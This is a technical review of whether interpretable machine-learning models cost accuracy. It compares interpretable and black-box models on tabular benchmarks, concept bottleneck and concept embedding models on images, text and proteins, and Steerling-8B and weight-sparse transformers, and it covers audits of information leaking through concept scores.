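Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, offer a way to tell when Rudin should be right. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone has marked some of the available models as interpretable, without looking at the training data, and that the learner must choose among those. The chosen model's error then has two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best model in the permitted class. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a model using a limited sample.

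Removing models from a class can never lower its approximation error, because the best model may be among those removed. But it often lowers the estimation error, since there are fewer models that fit the sample by luck. The accuracy cost depends on which effect is larger. Here is an invented example, with errors in percentage points and estimation error falling in proportion to the amount of data:

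| Training data | Permitted models | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original amount | All | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Original amount | Interpretable only | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Ten times as much | All | 2 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Ten times as much | Interpretable only | 4 | 0.2 | 4.2 |

With the original data, requiring an interpretable model improves accuracy by 2 points. With ten times as much data, it reduces accuracy by 1.6 points. The interpretable and unrestricted models tie at twice the original data, where each has a total error of 5. Estimation error can also shrink more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, which is the usual rate in the standard bounds. The models then tie at four times the original data, and at ten times the total error is about 4.6 for the interpretable model and 3.9 for the unrestricted one.

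Dziugaite and colleagues place the Rashomon results in the case where restricting models to the interpretable class raises approximation error only slightly and lowers estimation error by more. Noisy tabular datasets with a few thousand rows are plausible examples. A task with millions of examples and nearly deterministic labels is more likely to resemble the bottom half of the table if the interpretable class can't represent the full relationship.

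A constraint can also make a good model harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a rule made of three lists of conditions, where the answer is yes if every condition on at least one list holds. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can learn such rules in general if it must output them in that form. An efficient algorithm can learn the same rules if it can write each one as a single long list of either-or statements that must all hold, though it may need more examples. With 100 yes-or-no features, it has to consider 8 million possible statements. A developer may therefore never find the short version, even though it gives the same answers as the long one and is just as accurate.

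### Recent comparisons on tables

Theory does not determine the size of the gap, so it has to be measured. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared interpretable and black-box models on 386 benchmark–dataset pairs from four collections. Their most accurate black box was TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. This is a neural network that learns general patterns in advance, then uses the labelled rows of a new table to make predictions without further training. CatBoost, a more conventional black box, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular kind of additive model, and TICL³ is the paper's own method. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

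| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | TICL³ | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 76.4 |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0 | 86.6 | 87.7 | 86.5 | 80.6 |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 73.8 |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 83.3 | 82.5 | 78.0 |

EBMs were 1.4 to 5.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. Compared with CatBoost, they ranged from 2 points less accurate to 0.1 points more accurate. Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, which were the usual standard for tables when Rudin first made it, and less well against the newest networks. Logistic regression was 6 to 11 points less accurate than TabICLv2, which fits Rudin's later view that linear models are often too simple.

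The gaps were wider on tasks where the answer is a number. On 119 such datasets, Eisenberg and colleagues measured error as a fraction of the spread of the answers and found 0.479 for TabICLv2, 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.601 for EBMs.

These averages don't refute the claim that an accurate interpretable model usually exists. They include datasets with little noise, to which the claim doesn't apply, and another interpretable model might do better than an EBM on any given table. Eisenberg and colleagues also used at most 1,600 training rows per dataset. According to the constraint analysis, such small samples should favour the simpler model. One possible reason they didn't is that TabICLv2 has already learned from other tables what patterns to expect, which would lower its estimation error. An analysis that counts only the examples in the current dataset leaves this out.

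Black-box models for tabular data are also improving quickly. Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex networks had made no progress on many noisy problems. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets, where a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular has a win rate of about 95%. That rate is hard to reconcile with all methods performing alike on tabular data in general, although it measures how often a model wins, not by how much.

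*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but compared them only with each other, not with uninterpretable ones. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no answers, so a developer who tries only one may overestimate the accuracy cost. Billa and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), as strong evidence against a trade-off, though one that focused on additive models.

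### Interpretable models built on black boxes

TICL³ is nearly as accurate as TabICLv2, coming within 0.3 to 1.6 points, but its readable weights only partly explain each prediction. For each new case, it adds up the features using a set of weights, and a person can see how much each feature contributed. The weights change from case to case because TabICLv2 picks out the training rows most similar to the new case, and TICL³ fits a correction to TabICLv2's predictions on those rows. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that the weights don't show how a feature affected this selection. A feature with a weight of zero can still change the answer by changing which rows TabICLv2 selects.

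Two of their results suggest how much this matters. On ten datasets, a single set of weights for all cases reached 76.1% accuracy, and adding the case-by-case correction raised it to 89.9%. The second result comes from a faster variant that blends rules fitted in advance. In 43.8% of its predictions on real data, every weight for the predicted answer was zero, so the explanation was empty. In those cases, all the information about the input reached the answer through TabICLv2's choice of which rules to blend, which works much like a side channel. The variant's accuracy was still within 0.3 points of the main version's on all four collections.

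*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) takes a similar approach with KernelICL, whose predictions are weighted averages of the training labels. A person can see which training cases counted and by how much, but a foundation model determines which cases are similar. KernelICL reached 82.88% on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of TabICL, the network it builds on. Eisenberg and colleagues found it at least 2.4 points behind the newer TabICLv2 on the larger TALENT collection.

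### From tables to images

All of this evidence concerns simple maps from meaningful features to an answer. CORELS can use the rule "more than three prior offences" because a clerk has already recorded the number of offences. A photograph comes with no recorded value for "curved beak", so a concept model has to compute one from pixels before it can apply a simple rule. The tabular results don't show that it can do this without losing information. They support using a simple label predictor in a concept bottleneck model, but provide little evidence about the network that predicts the concepts.

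For images, Rudin responds with a different kind of readable step, the prototype network, which Chen, Li and colleagues developed. They add a layer to the end of an ordinary image network. During training, this layer selects parts of training images as prototypes for each class, which for blue jays might be the head or a patch of feathers. Given a new photograph of a bird, the network scores how closely parts of the image resemble each prototype. It then adds up the scores for each species, using learned weights, and picks the species with the highest total. A birdwatcher can see which part of the photograph the network matched to which prototype, and those matches determine the answer.

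Rudin describes these networks as "approximately as accurate" as the black-box networks they came from, but gives no figures. Even if the accuracy is equal, the result doesn't carry over directly to named concepts. A prototype is a piece of a picture, so nobody has to list in advance which properties matter, and the network can use whatever parts work best. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so two patches may score as similar because of their colour, their texture or something a person wouldn't notice, and the side-by-side pictures don't show which.

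The Rashomon argument does little to show that accurate interpretable models exist for image recognition, because Rudin applies it to noisy problems and classes image recognition as non-noisy. The evidence has to come from experiments with particular networks. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) states that many computer vision techniques gain interpretability without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. However, in one of the works it cites, by Koh and colleagues, the joint concept model for birds was a few points less accurate than the baselines.

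## Benchmark comparisons: concept models against end-to-end models

Koh and colleagues' concept models were less accurate than the end-to-end network on bird images but had lower error on knee x-rays. Researchers have since built concept models for other image sets, text classification and general language modelling, where no ready-made list of concepts determines the answer. The developers of these models ran most of the comparisons themselves and chose the baselines.

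### Knee x-rays and birds

The table gives Koh and colleagues' errors on both tasks. The ± figures are two standard deviations across repeated training runs.

| Model | Knee x-rays (root-mean-square error) | Birds (% misidentified) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent concept model | 0.435 ± 0.024 | 24.0 ± 1.2 |
| Sequential concept model | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 24.3 ± 0.6 |
| Joint concept model | 0.418 ± 0.004 | 19.9 ± 0.6 |
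| Standard end-to-end model | 0.441 ± 0.006 | 17.5 ± 0.8 |
| Multitask model | 0.425 ± 0.010 | 16.2 ± 0.2 |

On the x-rays, the sequential and joint models beat the standard one by 0.023, which is more than the variation between runs. The multitask model, which also learns from the concept labels but has no bottleneck, comes within 0.007 of them, and that difference could be due to chance. Most of the benefit probably comes from the concept labels, and the bottleneck seems to make little difference on this task.

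On the bird dataset, the independent and sequential models lose 6.5 to 6.8 points of accuracy, far more than the joint model. Koh and colleagues say the joint model does better because it can modify the concepts to improve its species predictions.

The two tasks differ in several ways that could explain the different results. Doctors use the ten knee concepts to assign the grade, so the concepts come close to defining the answer. The bird models predict 112 attributes with an average error of about 3%, or three or four wrong attributes per photograph. The knee models also use a small nonlinear label predictor, while the bird models use a linear one. Two tasks are too few to tell which difference matters most.

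The sequential knee model matched the standard one with a quarter of the data, but the benefit was smaller on birds. There, the joint and standard models were more accurate than the other two at every amount of data, and the joint model was slightly more accurate than the standard one when data was scarce.

Koh and colleagues also built a dataset on which the concept models were clearly more accurate than the standard model. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. In the training images, each species had its own type of place, so the background predicted the species. In the test images, they shuffled the places, so a robin might move from the sky to a grassy plain. The standard model identified 37.3% of the test birds correctly, compared with 51.8% for the joint model. Several species share each attribute, so the concept models were trained on "black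 wing" against many backgrounds and relied less on the scenery. Koh and colleagues warn that the advantage might not hold for other concepts or other changes to the images.

### Concept embedding models

An ordinary concept model passes one number to the label predictor for each concept, such as "white wings". Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replace that number with a vector, which is a list of numbers.

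1. The image network computes two vectors from the photograph, one to use if the wings are white and one to use if they are not.
2. A small scoring layer takes both vectors and outputs p, the probability that the wings are white.
3. The model passes on a mixture, p × (the "white" vector) + (1 − p) × (the "not white" vector).
4. A linear label predictor receives the mixtures for all the concepts and predicts the species.

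If p is 0.1, the mixture is mostly the "not white" vector. A birdwatcher who sees white wings can set p to 1, and the label predictor then receives only the "white" vector. To prepare the model for such corrections, the developers replaced each p with the true value a quarter of the time during training. Their bird model has 16 numbers per vector, so the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

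Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models matched or beat end-to-end networks of the same capacity. The clearest gain was on a task they built from CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photos. They made each of the 256 combinations of eight yes-or-no attributes a class, but gave the concept models only six of the attributes as concepts. The concepts are incomplete by design, because knowing all six still leaves four possible classes. Even so, the embedding model was about 5% more accurate than the end-to-end model.

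Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues credit the concept labels for this gain. The class already determines all eight attributes, so the labels add no new facts about any face, but they show which classes share an attribute. The model can therefore learn that attribute from every face that has it, which could help a lot with roughly 12,000 training images for 256 classes. A multitask baseline would show whether the bottleneck contributed anything, but the paper doesn't include one.

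The paper also includes a hybrid model, which has as many units in its concept layer as the embedding model but leaves most of them unnamed. Like the embedding model, the hybrid was about as accurate as the end-to-end network, so extra capacity in the concept layer is enough to recover the accuracy. But correcting the embedding model's concepts improved its answers, while correcting the hybrid's had little effect.

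The vectors also contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that photographs with the most similar "white wings" vectors tended to show birds of the same species. A person reads one probability for white wings, while the label predictor receives 16 numbers that also contain information about the species. This extra information counts as leakage under the definition used for ordinary concept models.

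Models that allow less leakage lose more accuracy when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga later varied the number of concepts used to train ordinary bird models. The independent models, whose concept scores are never adjusted to help predict the species, were among those that lost the most accuracy when the list of concepts was incomplete.

### Concept lists written by language models

All of these models need someone to label the concepts in thousands of images. Newer designs replace the labels with the output of a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text. The best known is the label-free concept bottleneck model. In this design, a language model lists visual features that would help to identify each class, and CLIP, a vision-language model, scores how well each listed feature matches each training image. An image network learns to reproduce these scores,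 and a linear layer with most of its weights pushed to zero learns to predict the class from them.

Other designs change one of these steps. Language-in-a-Bottle and the post-hoc concept model skip training the image network and feed CLIP's scores directly to the linear layer, so CLIP has to process every new image. The vision-language-guided model uses an object detector to check whether and where each concept appears, and discards weak detections. Discover-then-name reverses the order, first finding recurring patterns inside a trained network and then using CLIP to name them.

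These models can cover far more subjects than CUB does, but they tend to be less accurate than opaque networks, even in the developers' own results for the label-free, post-hoc and discover-then-name models. Errors in CLIP's scores could be a cause, along with incomplete concept lists and linear label predictors. *Chat-CBM* (2025) replaces the linear label predictor with a general-purpose language model that receives no further training. This was more accurate than ordinary concept models on image sets with human concept labels, including CUB. On image sets without them, it was less accurate than Language-in-a-Bottle when the latter was trained on all the data, and *Chat-CBM* attributes most of the difference to noise in the automatic concept scores.

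An independent study, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026), compared the concepts in Language-in-a-Bottle, label-free and vision-language-guided models with expert annotations on three datasets. Every model was given the experts' list of concepts, so a badly chosen list could not explain any errors.

Debole and colleagues found that the vision-language models' labels could differ noticeably from the experts'. In many cases, the concept models still predicted the right class from poor concepts. For example, a model might wrongly detect a necktie in a photograph and use it to correctly classify the person as a man. Across models, task accuracy was not strongly related to concept quality.

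Their study also tests for leakage. They rank the concepts by how closely the true values correlate with the class, then train a simple classifier on the true values of only the least relevant concepts. This classifier should do badly, and if a second one trained on the model's predicted values for the same concepts does better, the predicted values must carry information about the class that the true values lack.

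### Text classification

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar method to text. ChatGPT writes a list of 208 to 476 concepts for each dataset, such as "overpriced" for restaurant reviews. A separate model scores how similar each text is to each concept, and RoBERTa, a mid-sized language model, learns to reproduce the scores. The baseline is the same RoBERTa model trained to predict the classes directly. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

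| | Film reviews (SST2) | Yelp reviews | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| End-to-end RoBERTa | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |
| Concept model, original scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Concept model, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |

With the original concept scores, the concept model is 4.5 to 5 points less accurate than the end-to-end model on three datasets and 0.9 points less accurate on the fourth. Automatically correcting the training scores almost eliminates the gap, and the concept model is then slightly more accurate on two datasets. Sun and colleagues conclude that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

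The correction makes that conclusion weaker than it seems. ChatGPT wrote the concepts separately for each class, so every concept belongs to one class. The correction sets a concept's score to zero whenever the training text belongs to a different class. For example, if a positive review calls a restaurant "overpriced but wonderful", the score for "overpriced" becomes zero because that concept comes from the list for negative reviews, even though the review mentions the price. The model therefore learns to give "overpriced" a high score only when a review is also negative. The test accuracy is valid, because the correction uses only training labels. But each concept's score now partly reflects which class the text belongs to, and that could account for most of the 3.5-point average improvement.

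The concepts affect the model's answers. When Sun and colleagues removed the "overpriced" unit from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about the price. Because the other 21% did not, the unit seems to have responded to something else as well.

### Generating text and proteins

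A classifier chooses among a few classes, whereas a language model has to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. A short list of concepts doesn't hold enough information for this. Sun and colleagues' text generator, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, therefore has a side channel, a layer of unnamed units, alongside a few named concepts such as the four topics in AG News. To keep the topic out of the side channel, a small classifier tries to detect it from the unnamed units during training, and training adjusts the units so that it can't.

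Sun and colleagues measured the quality of the generated text by its perplexity under the original Llama 3. A perplexity of 12 means that each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 12 equally likely options, so lower numbers usually indicate more fluent text. The concept model had a higher perplexity than an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3 on three of the four datasets (116 against 85, 18.3 against 12.5, and 13.0 against 6.6 on Yelp reviews) and a lower one on DBpedia (38 against 42). Sun and colleagues consider these differences small because the perplexity of garbled text can reach about 500, although on Yelp reviews the concept model's perplexity was roughly double that of the ordinary model.

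A much larger attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Just before the model predicts a token, it rebuilds its internal state as a sum of three parts: named concepts, concepts it discovered without labels, and a residual that holds whatever is left. The prediction layer is linear, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each part contributes to each token. The named and discovered concepts together account for 88% of the prediction, and the residual accounts for the rest. The share from named concepts alone may be lower.

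To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept module at four compute budgets. Some were ordinary language models, which write from left to right. Others were diffusion models like Steerling-8B, which learn to fill in masked tokens. For each type, they fitted the lowest loss at compute budget C with the formula

loss = a × C^α

where a more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. For the ordinary models, α was −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. For the diffusion models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. Taken at face value, the gap shrinks with scale. A thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the concept models' loss by about 7% (ordinary) or 12% (diffusion) relative to the models without concepts.

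Madsen and colleagues argue that the steeper slopes are misleading because the concept library is the same size in every model. It takes up too much of the smallest models and raises their loss, which makes the later improvement look faster. Their large model, Steerling-8B, supports this explanation. The formula predicted a loss of about 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off came closer, at 2.61. They conclude that the concepts raise loss by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. The small models' results are consistent with that, but this comparison has no matching 8-billion-parameter model without concepts, so it can't show whether the conclusion holds at that size.

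Guide Labs instead compares Steerling-8B with other organisations' models. The scores in the table come from Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a web summary of the technical report. The last column averages the scores on the five non-mathematics tests.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven tests | Average without mathematics |
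|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Guide Labs says Steerling-8B averages within about 10% of the other models and beats those with comparable budgets. It does beat LLaMA2 and DeepSeek, but LLaDA, another diffusion model with a comparable budget, scored 10 points higher. Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes from the mathematics tests, and the last phase of its training included extra mathematics and code. On the other five tests, it has the lowest average of the seven models. It also had the least compute, so the table doesn't show how much accuracy was lost to the concepts rather than to differences in compute and training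 data.

Researchers have also applied concept models to proteins, which a language model can treat as sequences of letters. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) trains models to predict parts of a protein through biophysical properties, and reports no significant loss compared with unconstrained models. It also compares the concept model with two conditional models, which receive the true properties as an extra input. With 24 million parameters, the concept model's perplexity was 4.29, between the conditional models' 4.07 and 4.57. With 150 million, it was 3.20, against 2.62 and 2.74. The concept model had to predict the properties that the conditional models were given, so this difference is not an accuracy cost in the usual sense.

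### Weight-sparse models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models easier to understand without choosing any concepts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each unit connects to just a few others. Nothing requires a unit to have a meaning, so these models have no readable intermediate step. The researchers hope that people can work out afterwards what the units do.

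Gao and colleagues took 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string of text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The parts that remained were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One sparse model needed only 12 nodes and 9 connections to close quotations. The researchers could see that another model determined how deeply a list was nested by averaging over the preceding text, and they correctly predicted that a very long list would cause errors.

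Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute, both to train and to run, than ordinary models with similar capabilities. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser increases the loss. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists both the scaling problem and the extra compute as limitations.

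### Whether the gap grows

The number of classes does not predict the accuracy gap well. Concept models did better on four knee grades than on 200 bird species, but the embedding model beat its baseline on 256 classes of faces. In Sun and colleagues' uncorrected results, the dataset with the most classes has the smallest gap, probably because it is easy. The end-to-end model gets 99% of it right. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the number of classes, which would require keeping the images, the network and the source of the concepts the same.

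On harder tasks, developers seem to loosen the bottleneck more than they sacrifice performance. The knee model needs only ten scores, while the embedding model for birds passes on 16 numbers per concept and both text generators add unnamed units. Developers can also recover accuracy with a more complex label predictor, as Knab and colleagues note, but that too makes the model harder to interpret. If the gap stays small because the bottleneck gets wider, it understates how much accuracy a strict bottleneck would lose.

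The evidence on model size is limited. Guide Labs' experiment is the only one here that compares matched language models across several sizes, and the company has a commercial interest in the result. The protein models and their conditional baselines share only two sizes.

### Equal accuracy with unused concepts

A concept model can match its baseline through leakage rather than through its concepts. For example, Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with a very low weight on the concept labels. When they replaced its predicted concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly, because the label predictor had learned to use other information in the scores.

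*Chat-CBM* found a similar problem on the image dataset PBC, where standard concept models classified images accurately but correcting their concepts did not help. Concept models can also be more accurate on CUB than the attribute annotations should allow.

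## Audits: where the accuracy of concept models comes from

If a concept model is more accurate than its annotations alone would allow, extra information must be reaching the label predictor, either inside the concept scores or by a route that bypasses them. Researchers audit trained models for this information. They train small classifiers, called probes, to predict the answer from the concept scores, or they hide part of the input and record which scores change.

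### Why a score carries more than a yes or no

A yes-or-no entry for "curved beak" holds at most 1 bit of information. A score rounded to two decimals has 101 possible values and can hold up to 6.7 bits. Identifying the species of a CUB bird takes about 7.6 bits, so two such scores could in principle be enough.

The information in a score of 0.83 for "curved beak" depends on how the network computed it. The beak may be only slightly curved, or the photograph may be blurred. The network may also have learned that grey birds with long wings tend to have curved beaks, in which case the score partly reflects the wings. The label predictor can use any such pattern that helps predict the species.

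Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that such patterns arise even when the concept network is trained without information about the task. The task was to classify images of handwritten digits as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the researchers removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a classifier given their true values could do no better than chance, or 50% accuracy. The researchers trained the concept network first, then trained a second network on its scores, which reached 69% accuracy.

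Their explanation is that a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", and that this distance differs from one digit to another, even among digits that are clearly not fours. In this experiment, the "is a four" score closely followed the main direction in which the images varied, and an image's position along that direction was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

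Meaningless concepts have the same effect. Mahinpei and colleagues used random boundaries through the space of images as concepts, and the concept scores leaked more information as more of these were added. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the same trend in models that add a concept layer to a finished network. As the number of random projections grows, the accuracy of these models approaches that of a classifier with no concept layer. Switching to yes-or-no values only partly fixes the problem, because even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than Mahinpei and colleagues expected.

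Leakage increases when the concept list is incomplete and the two parts of the model train jointly. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two concepts settle the answer half the time and leave an even guess otherwise, so the best possible accuracy from their true values is 75%. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5, and a network given the two true values reached 0.875. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75.

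Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in Koh and colleagues' knee x-ray task. They trained models with only one of the ten clinical concepts and compared each with an "oracle", a predictor that received the true value of that concept. The oracles had root-mean-square errors of 0.59 to 0.80, and the jointly trained models had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The best joint model matched the 0.441 that Koh and colleagues reported for an end-to-end network, despite having a single named concept. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that in joint training "there is no concept bottleneck".

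They describe the sequential models, whose concept scores are never trained on the grade, as similar to the oracles. But the sequential models matched or beat the oracle on all ten concepts, by up to 0.09, even though they had to predict each concept from the x-ray. That fits Mahinpei and colleagues' finding that scores leak even without joint training, though much less than with it.

### Measures of leakage

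Skirzyński and colleagues use two published measures based on mutual information. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's prediction of it, and Y the answer. Leaving aside any rescaling, the measures are:

concept-task leakage = average over concepts of [I(Ĉᵢ;Y) − I(Cᵢ;Y)]

interconcept leakage = average over pairs of concepts of [I(Ĉᵢ;Ĉⱼ) − I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ)]

Concept-task leakage is how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does. Interconcept leakage is how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. Both are zero if the predictions carry no information beyond the concept values.

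Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a measure that treats all the concepts together:

I(Y;Ĉ|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|Ĉ,C)

Makonnen and colleagues' measure is how much the predictions reveal about the answer to someone who already knows every true concept value. It can differ from the other two measures. In a variation of the two-lamp example, the question is still whether exactly one lamp is on, but the concept list now includes both lamps. The right lamp's score encodes only that lamp's state, but the decimals of the left lamp's score also encode the state of the right one. The left score alone is now enough to answer the question, while the left lamp's true state is not, so concept-task leakage averages 0.5 bit over the two concepts. Interconcept leakage is 1 bit. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is zero because the two true values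 already determine the answer.

Their measure cannot exceed the omitted information, I(Y;X|C), because the predictions come from the input, so it is zero when the concepts are complete. The voted CUB labels are complete as long as no two species share a list, in which case the measure would be zero however the model computed its scores. To detect species cues in the scores, an auditor needs per-photograph labels or a different test.

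All these quantities have to be estimated from data. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then take the difference between their losses. On artificial data, the estimates generally fell as they reduced the leakage they had built in. But the estimates also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for an actual amount of information.

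A low leakage value can also mislead. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a concept-task leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model (CEM), which passes on a vector for each concept, and 0.108 for a design that represents concepts as probability distributions. An energy-based design scored 0.002, but it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept scores can contain little leaked information even if they don't affect the predicted label. Each figure comes from a single training run.

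### Why training does not enforce a bottleneck

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows directly from how developers train these models. The training loss rewards predicting the answer and being able to recover each concept Cⱼ from its own part of the layer, Zⱼ. The second reward raises I(Zⱼ;Cⱼ), the information that Zⱼ holds about its concept. No part of the loss lowers I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information that Zⱼ holds about the input X beyond the concept. Zⱼ could even encode the whole photograph and still satisfy the concept loss perfectly, as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

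In statistical terms, training makes Zⱼ sufficient for its concept but doesn't make it minimal, and a true bottleneck must be both. The layer may be narrow, using 112 numbers to describe a bird, but the number of units doesn't limit what each unit encodes.

The argument also explains why developers have trouble choosing the number to enter when a person corrects a concept. If Zⱼ encoded only whether the beak is curved, each answer would correspond to one known distribution of values. Because Zⱼ also varies with other properties of the photograph, many values are compatible with "yes". Koh and colleagues work around this by using the 95th percentile, which Almudévar and colleagues show can be a poor approximation.

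To test for extra information, Almudévar and colleagues left known properties of the images off the concept list and checked whether the concept layer still encoded them. Their score is the share of the uncertainty about an omitted property that the layer removes, beyond what the true concepts remove. In one dataset of computer-drawn objects in rooms, the task is to name the object's shape. The viewing angle is irrelevant to this task, but the CBM's layer removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about the angle, compared with 40.9% for the CEM and 42.7% for an end-to-end network.

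On CUB, the CBM and the end-to-end network both scored only 3.8%. This is not strong evidence of a clean layer, because the attributes left on the list probably predict most of the hidden ones, leaving little for the layer to add.

Another of their datasets shows how much accuracy can depend on the extra information. The task was to name the shape of an object on a robot arm from concepts that reveal little about shape. The standard CBM was right 99.9% of the time, but accuracy fell to 24.9% when the researchers added a strong training penalty on information beyond the concepts.

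### What the bird annotations support

CUB's true concept values are uncertain, so an audit of bird models has to start with the labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels match the original per-photograph labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. They attribute the mismatch partly to the vote, which ignores hidden body parts and differences within a species. The rest comes from mistakes by the crowdworkers. One person labelled each photograph, and some workers recorded, for example, a tail colour when the picture showed only the head.

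Crowdworkers also recorded how certain they were. Keeping only the most certain labels discards nearly half the pairs but raises agreement by just two points, to 84%, so guessing explains little of the disagreement. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the crowdworker recorded an attribute that the voted list marks as absent.

By these figures, a model that predicted exactly what the crowdworkers recorded would match the voted labels on about 82% of pairs. A perfect detector might do somewhat better, since some of the disagreement comes from crowdworkers' mistakes. The CBM and CEM in the audit matched about 95%. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model can get so far above 82% only by recognising the species and predicting its typical attributes, visible or not.

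They then measured how well the attributes identify the species without any image network. They gave each photograph's true attribute labels to logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, classifying 37.5% of the test birds correctly. Guessing would get 0.5%, so the attributes are informative, but common concept models exceed 70%.

A concept model that uses only the named attributes could still score above 37.5%. The labels contain errors, and a network trained on thousands of photographs may average some of them out. An image model can also detect how curved a beak is, while the label records only whether it is curved. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as the centre of a "reference band". A model at 45% could plausibly be using only the named attributes, but a score of 75% needs a further explanation.

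### Probing the exposed scores

Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether a model's human-readable scores account for its predictions. They trained one linear probe to predict the species from those scores and another to predict it from the same scores converted to yes or no. For the CEM, they trained a third probe on the vectors its label predictor receives. The table gives species accuracy in per cent.

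| Training labels | Model | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on yes-or-no values | Probe on vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per photograph | CEM | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| Per photograph | CBM | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| Voted | CEM | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Voted | CBM | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |

With per-photograph labels, the CEM is 15 points more accurate than a probe trained on its probabilities. The same kind of probe recovers the CEM's full accuracy from its vectors, so a weak probe doesn't explain the gap. The vectors therefore contain information that a person who reads only the probabilities can't see.

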